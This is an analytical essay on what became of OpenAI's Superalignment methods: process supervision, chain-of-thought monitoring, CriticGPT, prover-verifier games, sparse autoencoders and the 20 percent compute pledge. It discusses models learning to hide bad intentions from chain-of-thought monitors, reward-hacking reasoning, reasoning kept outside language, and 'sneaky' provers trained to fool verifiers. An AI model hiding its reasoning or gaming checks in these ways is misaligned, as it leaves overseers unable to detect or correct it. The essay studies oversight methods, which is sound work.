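In May 2023 OpenAI presented rewarding the chain of thought as a safety benefit, but it now treats leaving it unrewarded as one. Pachocki dates OpenAI's interest in monitoring to the first successful reasoning experiments in mid-2023, so the two ideas existed at the company at almost the same time.

Process supervision and monitoring are both meant to let people oversee a model through its written reasoning. Process supervision aims to improve that reasoning, while monitoring uses it as evidence of what the model is trying to do. Training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide bad intentions instead of giving them up.

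One way to reconcile the process supervision results with OpenAI's later policy is to distinguish grading a model's reasoning for correctness from grading it for conduct. A grader who marks down cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is checking the maths, not the model's intentions. A grader who penalises the words "Let's hack" gives the model a reason to stop writing them. Lightman and colleagues tested only the first kind of grading, so their results don't conflict with the policy.

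But in 2023 OpenAI claimed a benefit beyond correctness, that process supervision would reward "an aligned chain-of-thought", which comes close to rewarding good thoughts. Pachocki's rule has no stated exception for checking the maths. Korbak and colleagues also group both kinds of grading together. They cite the 2022 and 2023 papers, and their examples include making a chain of thought use valid steps and keeping offensive content out of it. They warn that all such training might make the text a less faithful record of how the model decides.

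A better distinction is between grading a model's answer and grading its private reasoning. In 2023 a model's solution was both its reasoning and its answer, so grading one meant grading the other. A reasoning model writes a long private chain of thought and then a separate answer, so a lab could grade every line of a proof in the answer and leave the chain of thought ungraded. That would follow OpenAI's rule and still satisfy much of the 2023 recommendation, but the lab could no longer claim that people had approved the thinking itself. Grading the answer might also put some pressure on the private reasoning, because the same network writes both and habits learned in one can carry over to the other.

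So the conflict mainly affects the private chain of thought, not the answer. For the private chain of thought, OpenAI's present position seems the better choice for now. The 2023 claim that step rewards would produce honest reasoning was not tested in that year's paper, whereas monitoring has caught actual misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues are less absolute than Pachocki. They think some forms of process supervision might improve alignment substantially, and that a lab could reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning in return.

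Some contributors to the 2023 paper, both inside and outside OpenAI, shared this concern about process supervision. Bowen Baker, who stayed at OpenAI, is a senior author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Schulman and Sutskever, who had since left, endorsed it. None of the three has necessarily given up on process supervision.

A more recent proposal rejects the idea that labs must choose between training the reasoning and being able to read it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that ordinary training can erode the useful information in a chain of thought even if nobody grades it, so developers should train for that information directly. The method rewards a chain of thought for how much it helps predict the model's output:

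Information gained = uncertainty given the prompt − uncertainty given the prompt and the chain of thought

Suppose that the prompt alone leaves a 50 percent chance that the model will do something harmful, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the chain of thought typically makes an observer 89 percent sure either way, it removes half a bit. In the experiments, training on this measure restored much of the monitorability of models whose reasoning had become uninformative, and improved it in some models without that damage. This is a kind of process supervision that grades reasoning on how much it reveals, whether or not the content is correct or pleasant. It breaks OpenAI's rule as Pachocki states it, and a model that learned to satisfy the measure with convenient but incomplete explanations would be hard to catch.

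### A signal that is getting weaker

Pachocki also warns in his essay that OpenAI's evaluations indicate the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and he gives three causes.

Models now mix reasoning with communication during long tasks, as they write to people, exchange messages with other AIs and use tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to train a model's behaviour without also training its reasoning.

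Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. OpenAI had found it reassuring that models struggle to control their chains of thought, and this trend undermines that reassurance.

Finally, better pretraining has made models much more capable without written reasoning. The argument from working memory still applies to the hardest tasks, but fewer tasks are hard enough that a model must write its reasoning down.

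A change in model design may make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported, three days before the essay appeared, that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth, a technique that saves computing power but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. A rule against supervising the chain of thought can't protect that part. Korbak and colleagues had named such architectures as a threat to monitoring a year earlier.

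Pachocki still described monitoring as critical to studying the Astra models. But the case for leaving the chain of thought alone depends on what people can learn from it. If the text becomes much less informative, there will be less reason to keep the rule, and the old argument for grading steps will look stronger by comparison.

### Step checking returns in proofs

Ten months after reporting that process reward models had failed, DeepSeek returned to the problem those models were meant to solve. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning". Its task is writing proofs, where an outcome check isn't possible because the statement to be proved is known in advance and only the argument can be judged.

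Experts scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they were sound with minor gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The researchers trained a model, the verifier, to predict these scores. They instructed it to discuss the key steps and explain any errors before giving a score.

The verifier could earn full reward for giving the right score even if it invented the errors it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. With that check in the reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1.

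They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. The writer also had to assess its own proof, and its reward combined the two:

Reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

If a proof is fundamentally flawed and scores 0, the writer gets nothing for claiming it is perfect, but 0.24 for admitting the flaw and describing it accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The writer therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before handing in the proof, and gains a little by being honest about those it can't fix.

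With a large amount of computing at test time, the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

This design addresses each difficulty DeepSeek had reported in January. The researchers avoided having to define a step by giving the whole proof one score. To judge correctness, they ran the verifier many times, because repeated attempts are more likely to expose a real error, and used further runs to confirm the errors it found. They accepted that they would have to keep retraining the verifier as the writer's proofs became harder to check. In the last two rounds, labels from these repeated runs entirely replaced those from human experts.

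*DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore revives part of process supervision. The reward depends on whether the reasoning is valid, but the method lacks the feature that helped most in Lightman's simulation, a separate reward for each step. The verifier also reads only the finished proof, so the model's private thinking goes ungraded, which is close to the compromise described above. The paper cites neither the 2022 nor the 2023 study. DeepSeek seems to have come back to the idea because proofs required it, without anyone from the original teams there to argue for it.

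### Grading the procedure and the idea

In the original procedure, people label individual reasoning steps, and a process reward model trained on those labels scores solutions. More broadly, process supervision means basing the training signal on whether the reasoning steps are correct, wherever the labels come from. Chain-of-thought monitoring is not process supervision in either sense, because it rules out rewarding the model for correct reasoning steps.

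| Lab and date | Original procedure | Underlying idea | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Lightman and colleagues tested it on solutions from a version of GPT-4 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Level 1 | Level 1 | OpenAI researchers co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which cites the 2023 paper |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Not stated | Level 3 | DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, then dropped them |
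| DeepSeek, November 2025 | Level 0 | Level 3, in a looser form | *DeepSeekMath-V2* rewards valid proofs but does not score steps separately |

OpenAI's low grade for process supervision is better supported than its low grade for weak-to-strong generalization, a method the company had stopped mentioning. OpenAI's chief scientist has described a rule against using process supervision on the private chain of thought.

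The rule leaves other uses open, so OpenAI's grade could be too low. The company may score the steps of finished proofs or programs without having said so. The AI evaluators that Pachocki described would also be process-based, in Uesato and colleagues' sense, if they rewarded each action separately, but he did not say whether they do. In the interview, he described teaching models to evaluate partial progress as a research challenge for long tasks. This resembles the original reason for grading steps, because a year-long project gives almost no outcome to learn from on the first day.

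Anthropic researchers co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and Schulman endorsed it while at Thinking Machines. The available evidence does not show how either lab rewards reasoning during training, so both labs remain ungraded.

Distillation with feedback on every token could be mistaken for process supervision. The student model writes a solution, and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. This feedback is finer than a grade for each step, and it helps for a similar reason, because the student learns where it went wrong. But the score only measures agreement with the teacher. If the teacher would also have cancelled the sixes in 16/64, the student would get full marks for doing it. Using this technique would therefore not raise a lab's grade unless something else checked that the teacher's steps were correct.

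## Critic models, verifiers and interpretability

OpenAI published three more of the Superalignment team's methods in June and July 2024, after dissolving the team. One trained a model to find bugs in code, another trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check, and a third split GPT-4's internal activity into parts that people might be able to interpret. Almost all the bug-finding project's authors stayed at OpenAI that summer, but most of the authors on the checkable-solutions project had left by the end of August.

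### How CriticGPT learned to find bugs

In RLHF, a contractor who overlooks a bug in a model's code rewards the model for writing it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to help contractors find such bugs. It reads a question and an answer, then writes comments, each attached to a quoted part of the answer. In one example, ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens files only inside the folder "/safedir". Its function checked whether the file's path started with that name, and CriticGPT commented that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

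Training a critic is awkward because the people rating its comments may not know which ones are right. The researchers dealt with this by having contractors plant the bugs themselves:

1. A contractor edited code written by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if reviewing somebody else's work.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the edited code, to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
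3. The same contractor ranked three model-written critiques alongside the contractor's own description, and noted which of them had caught the bug.
4. The researchers trained a reward model on these ratings and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT against it.

Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspected that contractors agreed with each other less when they had no known bug to look for, which made the reward model less reliable.

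A longer critique catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms. To control this, the researchers had the model write 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total:

Total = reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 0.4 and criticises five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but with a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The researchers could therefore change the balance between score and length without retraining the model, although they did not know which balance would be best for RLHF.

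### What the human comparisons found

The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs and 63 percent of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. OpenAI would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to get the same improvement from a larger ChatGPT model without the special training, according to a rough extrapolation.

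McAleese and colleagues also tested people working with the critic. These pairs wrote more thorough reviews than people alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than the critic alone. They were no more thorough than the critic, so the people helped mainly by removing false alarms.

In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24 percent of cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second contractors lowered the rating that much only 6 percent of the time. The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24 percent figure covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. They still indicate that OpenAI's training data contained errors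 that one human reader had missed.

The researchers did not test what mattered most for the study's purpose, which was whether a model trained on ratings made with the critic's help would be better than one trained on ratings made without it. Training both models would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model, and acknowledged that a critic might introduce consistent biases of its own. The code samples were also short, and planted bugs differ from the mistakes models naturally make.

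The CriticGPT paper has six authors. A footnote marks only Leike as having left OpenAI, and the other five share equal credit. The project belonged to the Superalignment team's scalable oversight group, so it lost its team and its most senior author, but the people who had built the critic stayed at OpenAI, at least at first.

### The code reviewer in Codex

One of those five, Maja Trębacz, was still at OpenAI a year and a half later and had moved from research on critics to a product. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) described an automated code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of two models for Codex, its coding agent. They wrote that earlier research such as CriticGPT "shaped our methods", but that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

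CriticGPT received one question and one block of code, whereas the Codex reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs to check suspected problems. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 these abilities, the model found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it received only the changed lines. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

The team also settled the question of balance that McAleese and colleagues had left open, at least for a product. Programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, so the team accepted that theirs would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. It wanted comments with a high expected value:

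Value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In a made-up example, a comment is 70 percent likely to be right and would save an hour of work. If checking it takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, its value is 0.7 × 60 − 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 34 minutes. A comment about a spelling mistake might be 95 percent likely to be right but save only one minute. Its value is 0.95 × 1 − 5 − 0.05 × 10, or about −4.6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out.

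By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) a day from outside OpenAI. It also checked every pull request inside the company. Programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz presented the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice, meant to help people keep up with checking code as AI gets better at writing it.

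The 52.7 percent figure shows that programmers found the comments worth acting on, but not necessarily that the bugs were real. The reviewer also may not be fully independent, since the same underlying model writes code for Codex and reviews it. Programmers acted on 46 percent of comments about code that Codex had written, compared with 53 percent for human-written code. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of those in Codex's code, and its performance there fell faster with less computing power per review. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer remained similarly effective on both kinds of code. The gaps are modest, but both are in the direction one would expect if a model has trouble seeing its own mistakes.

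The purpose has changed too. CriticGPT was meant to help contractors give better ratings for training the next model, whereas the Codex reviewer helps programmers decide whether to accept a change. OpenAI also uses automated checks as reward models when it trains Codex to write code, and there it prefers false alarms to missed errors. But these checks score the code without a person in between, and Trębacz and colleagues did not trace them to CriticGPT, so that link is an inference.

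For grading, the method counts as present if OpenAI trains a model to point out errors in another model's output and people use its comments to judge that output. It was at level 3 in June 2024, when McAleese and colleagues tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT's real training data, and at level 4 by December 2025. The 2024 experiments are still the best evidence for the narrower original use, helping contractors rate answers for RLHF, and they support level 3.

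### Prover-verifier games

A critic helps people check whatever a model writes. The other approach is to train the model to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this on grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

The researchers first showed why their method might be necessary. When they rewarded a model only for right answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid. As the model's training went on, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. They made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI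 pits AI models against each other*.

The remedy was a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier estimates whether they are correct. In the main experiment, the prover had used about a thousand times as much pretraining compute as the verifier. A prompt tells the prover which of two roles to play. A helpful prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover should write wrong solutions that convince it. Training alternates between the two models:

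1. The researchers train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both.
2. They train the prover, in both roles, against that verifier.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

In the version that worked best, the prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for that problem. For a solution 0.8 points above the average, the rewards are:

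| Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

The sneaky prover exposes the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier accepts any solution with tidy formatting, the sneaky prover will learn to write tidily formatted but incorrect solutions, and the next verifier will train on examples of them. As the verifier gets better at rejecting these solutions, the helpful prover can score well only with reasoning that a small model can follow.

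Kirchner and colleagues defined the goal with two conditions. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong solution. They proved that both conditions hold exactly when the game has a certain equilibrium, in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover responds as well as it can. In the proof, provers can be any deterministic function, but language models are a narrower class and their outputs vary. In practice the researchers could look only for approximate versions of both conditions.

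### The price of being easy to check

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful prover became more accurate. Contractors got better and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Its final solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and were correct much more often.

The legible solutions were still less accurate than those from the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a "legibility tax", a term they took from Leike. They thought their estimate of it might be too high, because they had required the same text to serve as both working and explanation. Instead, one model could reason freely and a second could turn the result into a readable proof. They preferred this partly because pressure on the chain of thought might teach a model to hide its intentions, the same concern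 behind OpenAI's later rule against supervising the reasoning.

The most interesting claim is that solutions written for a small model are also clearer to people, but the evidence for it is uneven. The contractors' improvement on the helpful prover's solutions supports it directly. The researchers also reported that contractors did worse on the sneaky prover's later solutions, which would mean that tricks that fool a small model also fool people, but that result came from a pilot study whose design they described as potentially flawed. The 45-second limit makes the task harder than the maths alone would, and people with more time might not need such help on grade-school problems.

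The method also depended on the difference in size between the prover and the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth the size of the prover, measured by compute. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds. Training both models also required known correct answers, and the researchers left harder subjects and tasks without such answers to future work.

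The people who might have done that work were leaving. A footnote lists three of the paper's six authors, Leike, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, as having left OpenAI by the time it appeared. Kirchner, one of the two lead authors, had left by late August. Of the six, only Yining Chen, the other lead author, and Nat McAleese, who had also worked on CriticGPT, remained. Edwards had also co-written *Let's Verify Step by Step*, so at least five of that paper's ten authors had left by the end of the summer.

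### The "universal verifier"

A year later, a verifier featured in The Information's report on OpenAI's next major model, *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati. According to The Decoder's pre-launch summary of that report, *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, OpenAI was relying more on reinforcement learning, and especially on a "universal verifier" that automatically rated the quality of answers, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI had reportedly also used the verifier for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

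OpenAI's researchers were less specific in public. Noam Brown, who worked on the Olympiad model, said on a podcast quoted in the blog post *How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* that the team had seen "progress on hard-to-verify tasks", in contrast to its earlier focus on rewards that a computer can check. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, discussed the model on X. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reported that OpenAI had done "very little" to adapt the model to the competition and attributed its success to general advances in reinforcement learning and computing power. These statements are consistent with a universal verifier but don't confirm that one exists.

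*How Confident Are You, ChatGPT?* offers a different explanation, that the model learned to check itself because OpenAI rewarded confidence when it was right and penalised confidence when it was wrong. The evidence is that its published solutions contain remarks such as "Seems hard", and that it reported that it could not solve the last problem. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't rule out a separate verifier. OpenAI could have used one during training but not during the exam, and the solutions would look the same.

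Even if the original report was right, the universal verifier's connection to the 2024 paper is weak, because it rests on a partial resemblance. The Decoder described a model that grades answers. It did not mention a sneaky opponent, a deliberately small verifier or the aim of making answers easier for people to check, which distinguish prover-verifier games from ordinary AI grading. Kirchner and colleagues also needed known answers, whereas the universal verifier was supposed to work where none exist. A forum user called proverestimator asked whether the universal verifier might resemble a different method, prover-estimator debate, which the user thought similar to prover-verifier games. This speculation links the verifier to the 2024 paper only indirectly.

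Other researchers have also used the general design. The game dates from a 2021 paper by Anil and colleagues, and DeepSeek trained its proof-writing model against a verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. OpenAI could have built a universal verifier from its own earlier reward models without using anything from the 2024 experiments.

Prover-verifier games were therefore at level 2 at OpenAI in July 2024. Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family but did not identify any of them as a version that customers used. The method's provisional grade since then is level 0. This is one of the less certain grades, because a single technical account of the universal verifier could raise it to level 4. Kirchner and Leike's later work at Anthropic, on automated researchers, used weak-to-strong generalization instead, so it does not support a grade for prover-verifier games at Anthropic.

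### Looking inside the model

Interpretability was the part of the Superalignment plan that did not depend on a model's written output. The basic difficulty is that a single unit inside a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so reading units one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to describe the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

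Activity ≈ baseline + strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + …

For any piece of text, almost all the features have a strength of zero. If training succeeds, each remaining feature stands for something a person can name, such as a legal phrase or an error in a program.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied this to models ranging from GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, up to GPT-4 itself. In the GPT-4 series, the researchers chose a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. They expected it to contain many features without being too specialised in predicting the next word. They judged each autoencoder partly by how few features it used at a time, and partly by how well those features reproduced the original activity:

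Normalised error = reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activity

If always guessing the average gives an error of 2.0 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, the normalised error is 0.15. A perfect reconstruction would score 0, and always guessing the average would score 1.

A low score means that the features together capture most of the activity, but people may still be unable to understand each feature, and the list may omit ones that matter for safety, such as a sign that the model is deceiving its user. The experiments also used passages of only 64 tokens, perhaps 50 words, so they could not reveal features that depend on a long conversation.

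The work was at level 3 in June 2024, because OpenAI's customers used GPT-4. Leo Gao, who had worked on it and on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, stayed at the company. In 2025 he turned to sparse transformers, which are language models trained with most of their internal connections set to zero. The aim is much the same as with sparse autoencoders, but those are used to interpret an ordinary model after training, while a sparse transformer is simpler inside from the start. Gao worked on both projects, but any claim that one technique grew out of the other is an inference.

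Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI later listed "internal activation monitoring" among the safety work that code review complements. This could mean a simple classifier that reads a model's activations without an autoencoder. They did not say whether OpenAI used it routinely, and nine months later Pachocki still described monitors with access to a network's internals as something the company was pursuing.

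In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, an interpretability company, as one of four outside groups that would work inside OpenAI to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. This gives outside specialists a role, but the tools they use are not evidence of what OpenAI's own staff use. The wider aim of reading a model's internals was thus at least at level 2 at OpenAI in September 2026. Because level 2 is a minimum, the company may still have been using sparse autoencoders on its commercial models.

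## The pledge of 20 percent of compute

Teams in an AI lab compete for the specialised chips their research runs on. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it also promised the team a fifth of its computing power. The survival levels don't apply to this promise because they rate methods, but it does show how much the company would give up for the methods the team was developing. Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends partly on how its wording is interpreted.

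### What the wording leaves open

OpenAI made the promise twice in the same announcement. In the opening paragraph, it wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the figure and said the compute would go to solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment" over "the next four years".

The pledge was for 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company did not define "secured", but the word most naturally covers capacity it had contracted for as well as chips it was already using. The pledge excluded any compute OpenAI bought later, which matters a great deal because the company was expanding quickly.

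The schedule is harder to determine because "compute" can mean either chips or the work that chips do. A pledge of chips would have given the researchers a fifth of them in each of the four years, whereas OpenAI could have provided a fixed quantity of work in instalments, when it chose.

It is also unclear who would get the compute. "This effort" comes right after a mention of the new team, so it seems to mean that team. But the longer version names a problem rather than a team, and OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" while expecting "many teams to contribute", including by scaling new methods up to deployment. Compute that other teams spent on superintelligence alignment could therefore count toward the pledge. General safety work probably would not count, because OpenAI described the new work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models, misuse, disinformation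 and bias.

Most people understood the pledge more simply, as 20 percent of OpenAI's compute. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), without saying what the 20 percent was a share of. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post left out "to date", so its readers could have thought that the pledge included chips OpenAI had yet to buy. A year later, Salib still described the pledge in Lawfare as 20 percent of the company's computing resources for the team.

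All these versions are more generous than the literal text. OpenAI stood to gain from the misunderstanding because the announcement was also a recruitment notice, and researchers deciding whether to apply would have cared about the size of the compute budget.

### How much the readings differ

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the pledge's wording. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's capacity then doubled every year. The percentages below are shares of each year's capacity.

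| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 (100 units) | Year 2 (200 units) | Year 3 (400 units) | Year 4 (800 units) | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 20 units |
| 20 units in total, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 20 units |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 80 units |
| A fifth of current capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 300 units |

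Under the most generous reading, OpenAI promised fifteen times as much compute as under the least generous. OpenAI would have 1,500 units over the four years, so a promise of 20 units in total comes to 1.3 percent of its compute, and a promise of 20 units every year comes to 5.3 percent.

In the back-loaded version, researchers get one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Even those 17 units are only about 2 percent of the company's capacity by then. Faster growth would shrink the shares further. If capacity tripled every year, a steady five units a year would fall from 5 percent of capacity in the first year to about 0.2 percent in the fourth.

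The words "secured to date" rule out a fifth of current capacity, which is how many readers understood the pledge. Of the other two readings, 20 units every year seems more natural, because a company can normally use the chips it has secured for several years. But the wording is ambiguous, and OpenAI apparently never settled its meaning internally. One of Kahn's sources said there were no clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth.

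### What the team received

Kahn's half-dozen sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had an allocation in OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chip capacity for new projects. The sources said managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

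The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, former employees could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had been unaware of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, but their anonymity prevents outsiders from checking how close each of them was to the budget.

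In the April 2026 *New Yorker* article that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Farrow and Marantz reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its actual resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was "actually on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew repeated both findings, but it was summarising the *New Yorker*, so it is not separate confirmation. Some of the four may also have been among Kahn's sources.

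The age of the chips could matter as much as their number. The article does not make clear whether the four people's figure of 1 to 2 percent was a share of chips or already allowed for the chips' speed. If it was a share of chips, and the team's chips each did a third as much work as the rest, a 2 percent share would have supplied only about 0.7 percent of the company's computing power.

The researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, it does not dispute the 1 to 2 percent figure.

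These figures can be compared with each reading without knowing how much compute OpenAI had. For 2 percent of the company's compute to equal an even five units a year, capacity would have had to grow to 250 units, two and a half times the July 2023 base. To equal 20 units a year, it would have had to grow tenfold. At 1 percent, the required growth is fivefold and twentyfold. The team lasted about ten months, so it almost certainly received far less than 20 units a year. It probably received less than an even five too, though very rapid growth could have brought it close.

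The figure of 1 or 2 percent is easy to reconcile with the pledge only if OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute late in the four years. Such a schedule could have made sense, because the team planned to build an automated researcher first and then run it on vast amounts of compute. A group of about 25 people also might not have been able to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first year. The four years end in July 2027, so on this reading OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team, and in December 2026 it still had seven months to keep it.

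But there is little sign that OpenAI was following such a schedule. Kahn's source mentioned it only as one possibility that nobody had ruled out. The refused requests show that the team wanted more compute than it was getting, whether or not it could have used the full 20 percent. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If the company had been saving the compute for later, she could have told him so. Her reply is secondhand, and the *New Yorker* passage does not include her own account, but it fits the other evidence better than a hidden plan does.

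If OpenAI promised the compute to the Superalignment team, it broke the promise, because a team that no longer exists cannot receive its share in the fourth year. If it promised the compute to superintelligence alignment work across the company, other teams' work would count too, so the team's 1 to 2 percent doesn't show whether OpenAI kept the promise. OpenAI would need to show where the rest of the 20 percent went.

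The *New Yorker* estimated that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, which would value the total it was drawn from at over five billion. That much compute could have changed which experiments were possible. Kahn's source said the shortage had "stymied" the team's more ambitious ideas, but acknowledged that the team had produced the weak-to-strong paper. A lack of compute may also be why the CriticGPT researchers skipped their most important test as too expensive, although human labelling may have been part of the cost.

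### Whether Sutskever's fall made the difference

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI. Another disagreed and said the shortage had plagued the team "from the get-go".

Both accounts imply that the problem existed before November, but they disagree about how much changed that month. Leike said the team had been struggling "over the past few months", which is consistent with a decline, though he was explaining his resignation in May and had no need to go back to the previous summer.

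Sutskever's absence could also help explain the refusals. The team had to argue for its budget every quarter and for extra chips in between, and without Sutskever, Leike had to make the case to executives who outranked him. Revenge for the attempt to remove Altman seems a less likely explanation, since Murati, who helped decide on the requests, had supplied much of the evidence in Sutskever's memo against Altman.

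However, all of Kahn's sources said the team never came close to 20 percent. That includes the four and a half months between the announcement and the crisis, when Sutskever still had his full influence. Murati's reported remark that the pledge had never been realistic also suggests that the problem predated the crisis. So Sutskever's loss of standing probably reduced a small allocation further, but it can't explain why the allocation was small in the first place.

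Neither article gives the team's share of compute by date. The quarterly budgets from autumn 2023 and early 2024 would be strong evidence of how much he mattered, but they would not separate the effect of his absence from the effects of other changes at the time, such as greater demand for chips from OpenAI's products.

### From superintelligence alignment to "AI safety"

On July 22, 2024, two months after OpenAI dissolved the team, five US senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety and employment practices. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), they first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating to such research.

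The senators cited both the 2023 announcement and Kahn's article, but their paraphrase changed the terms of the pledge. Omitting "secured to date" made the promise larger, while replacing superintelligence alignment with AI safety made it much easier to keep. They also asked for a percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving a number.

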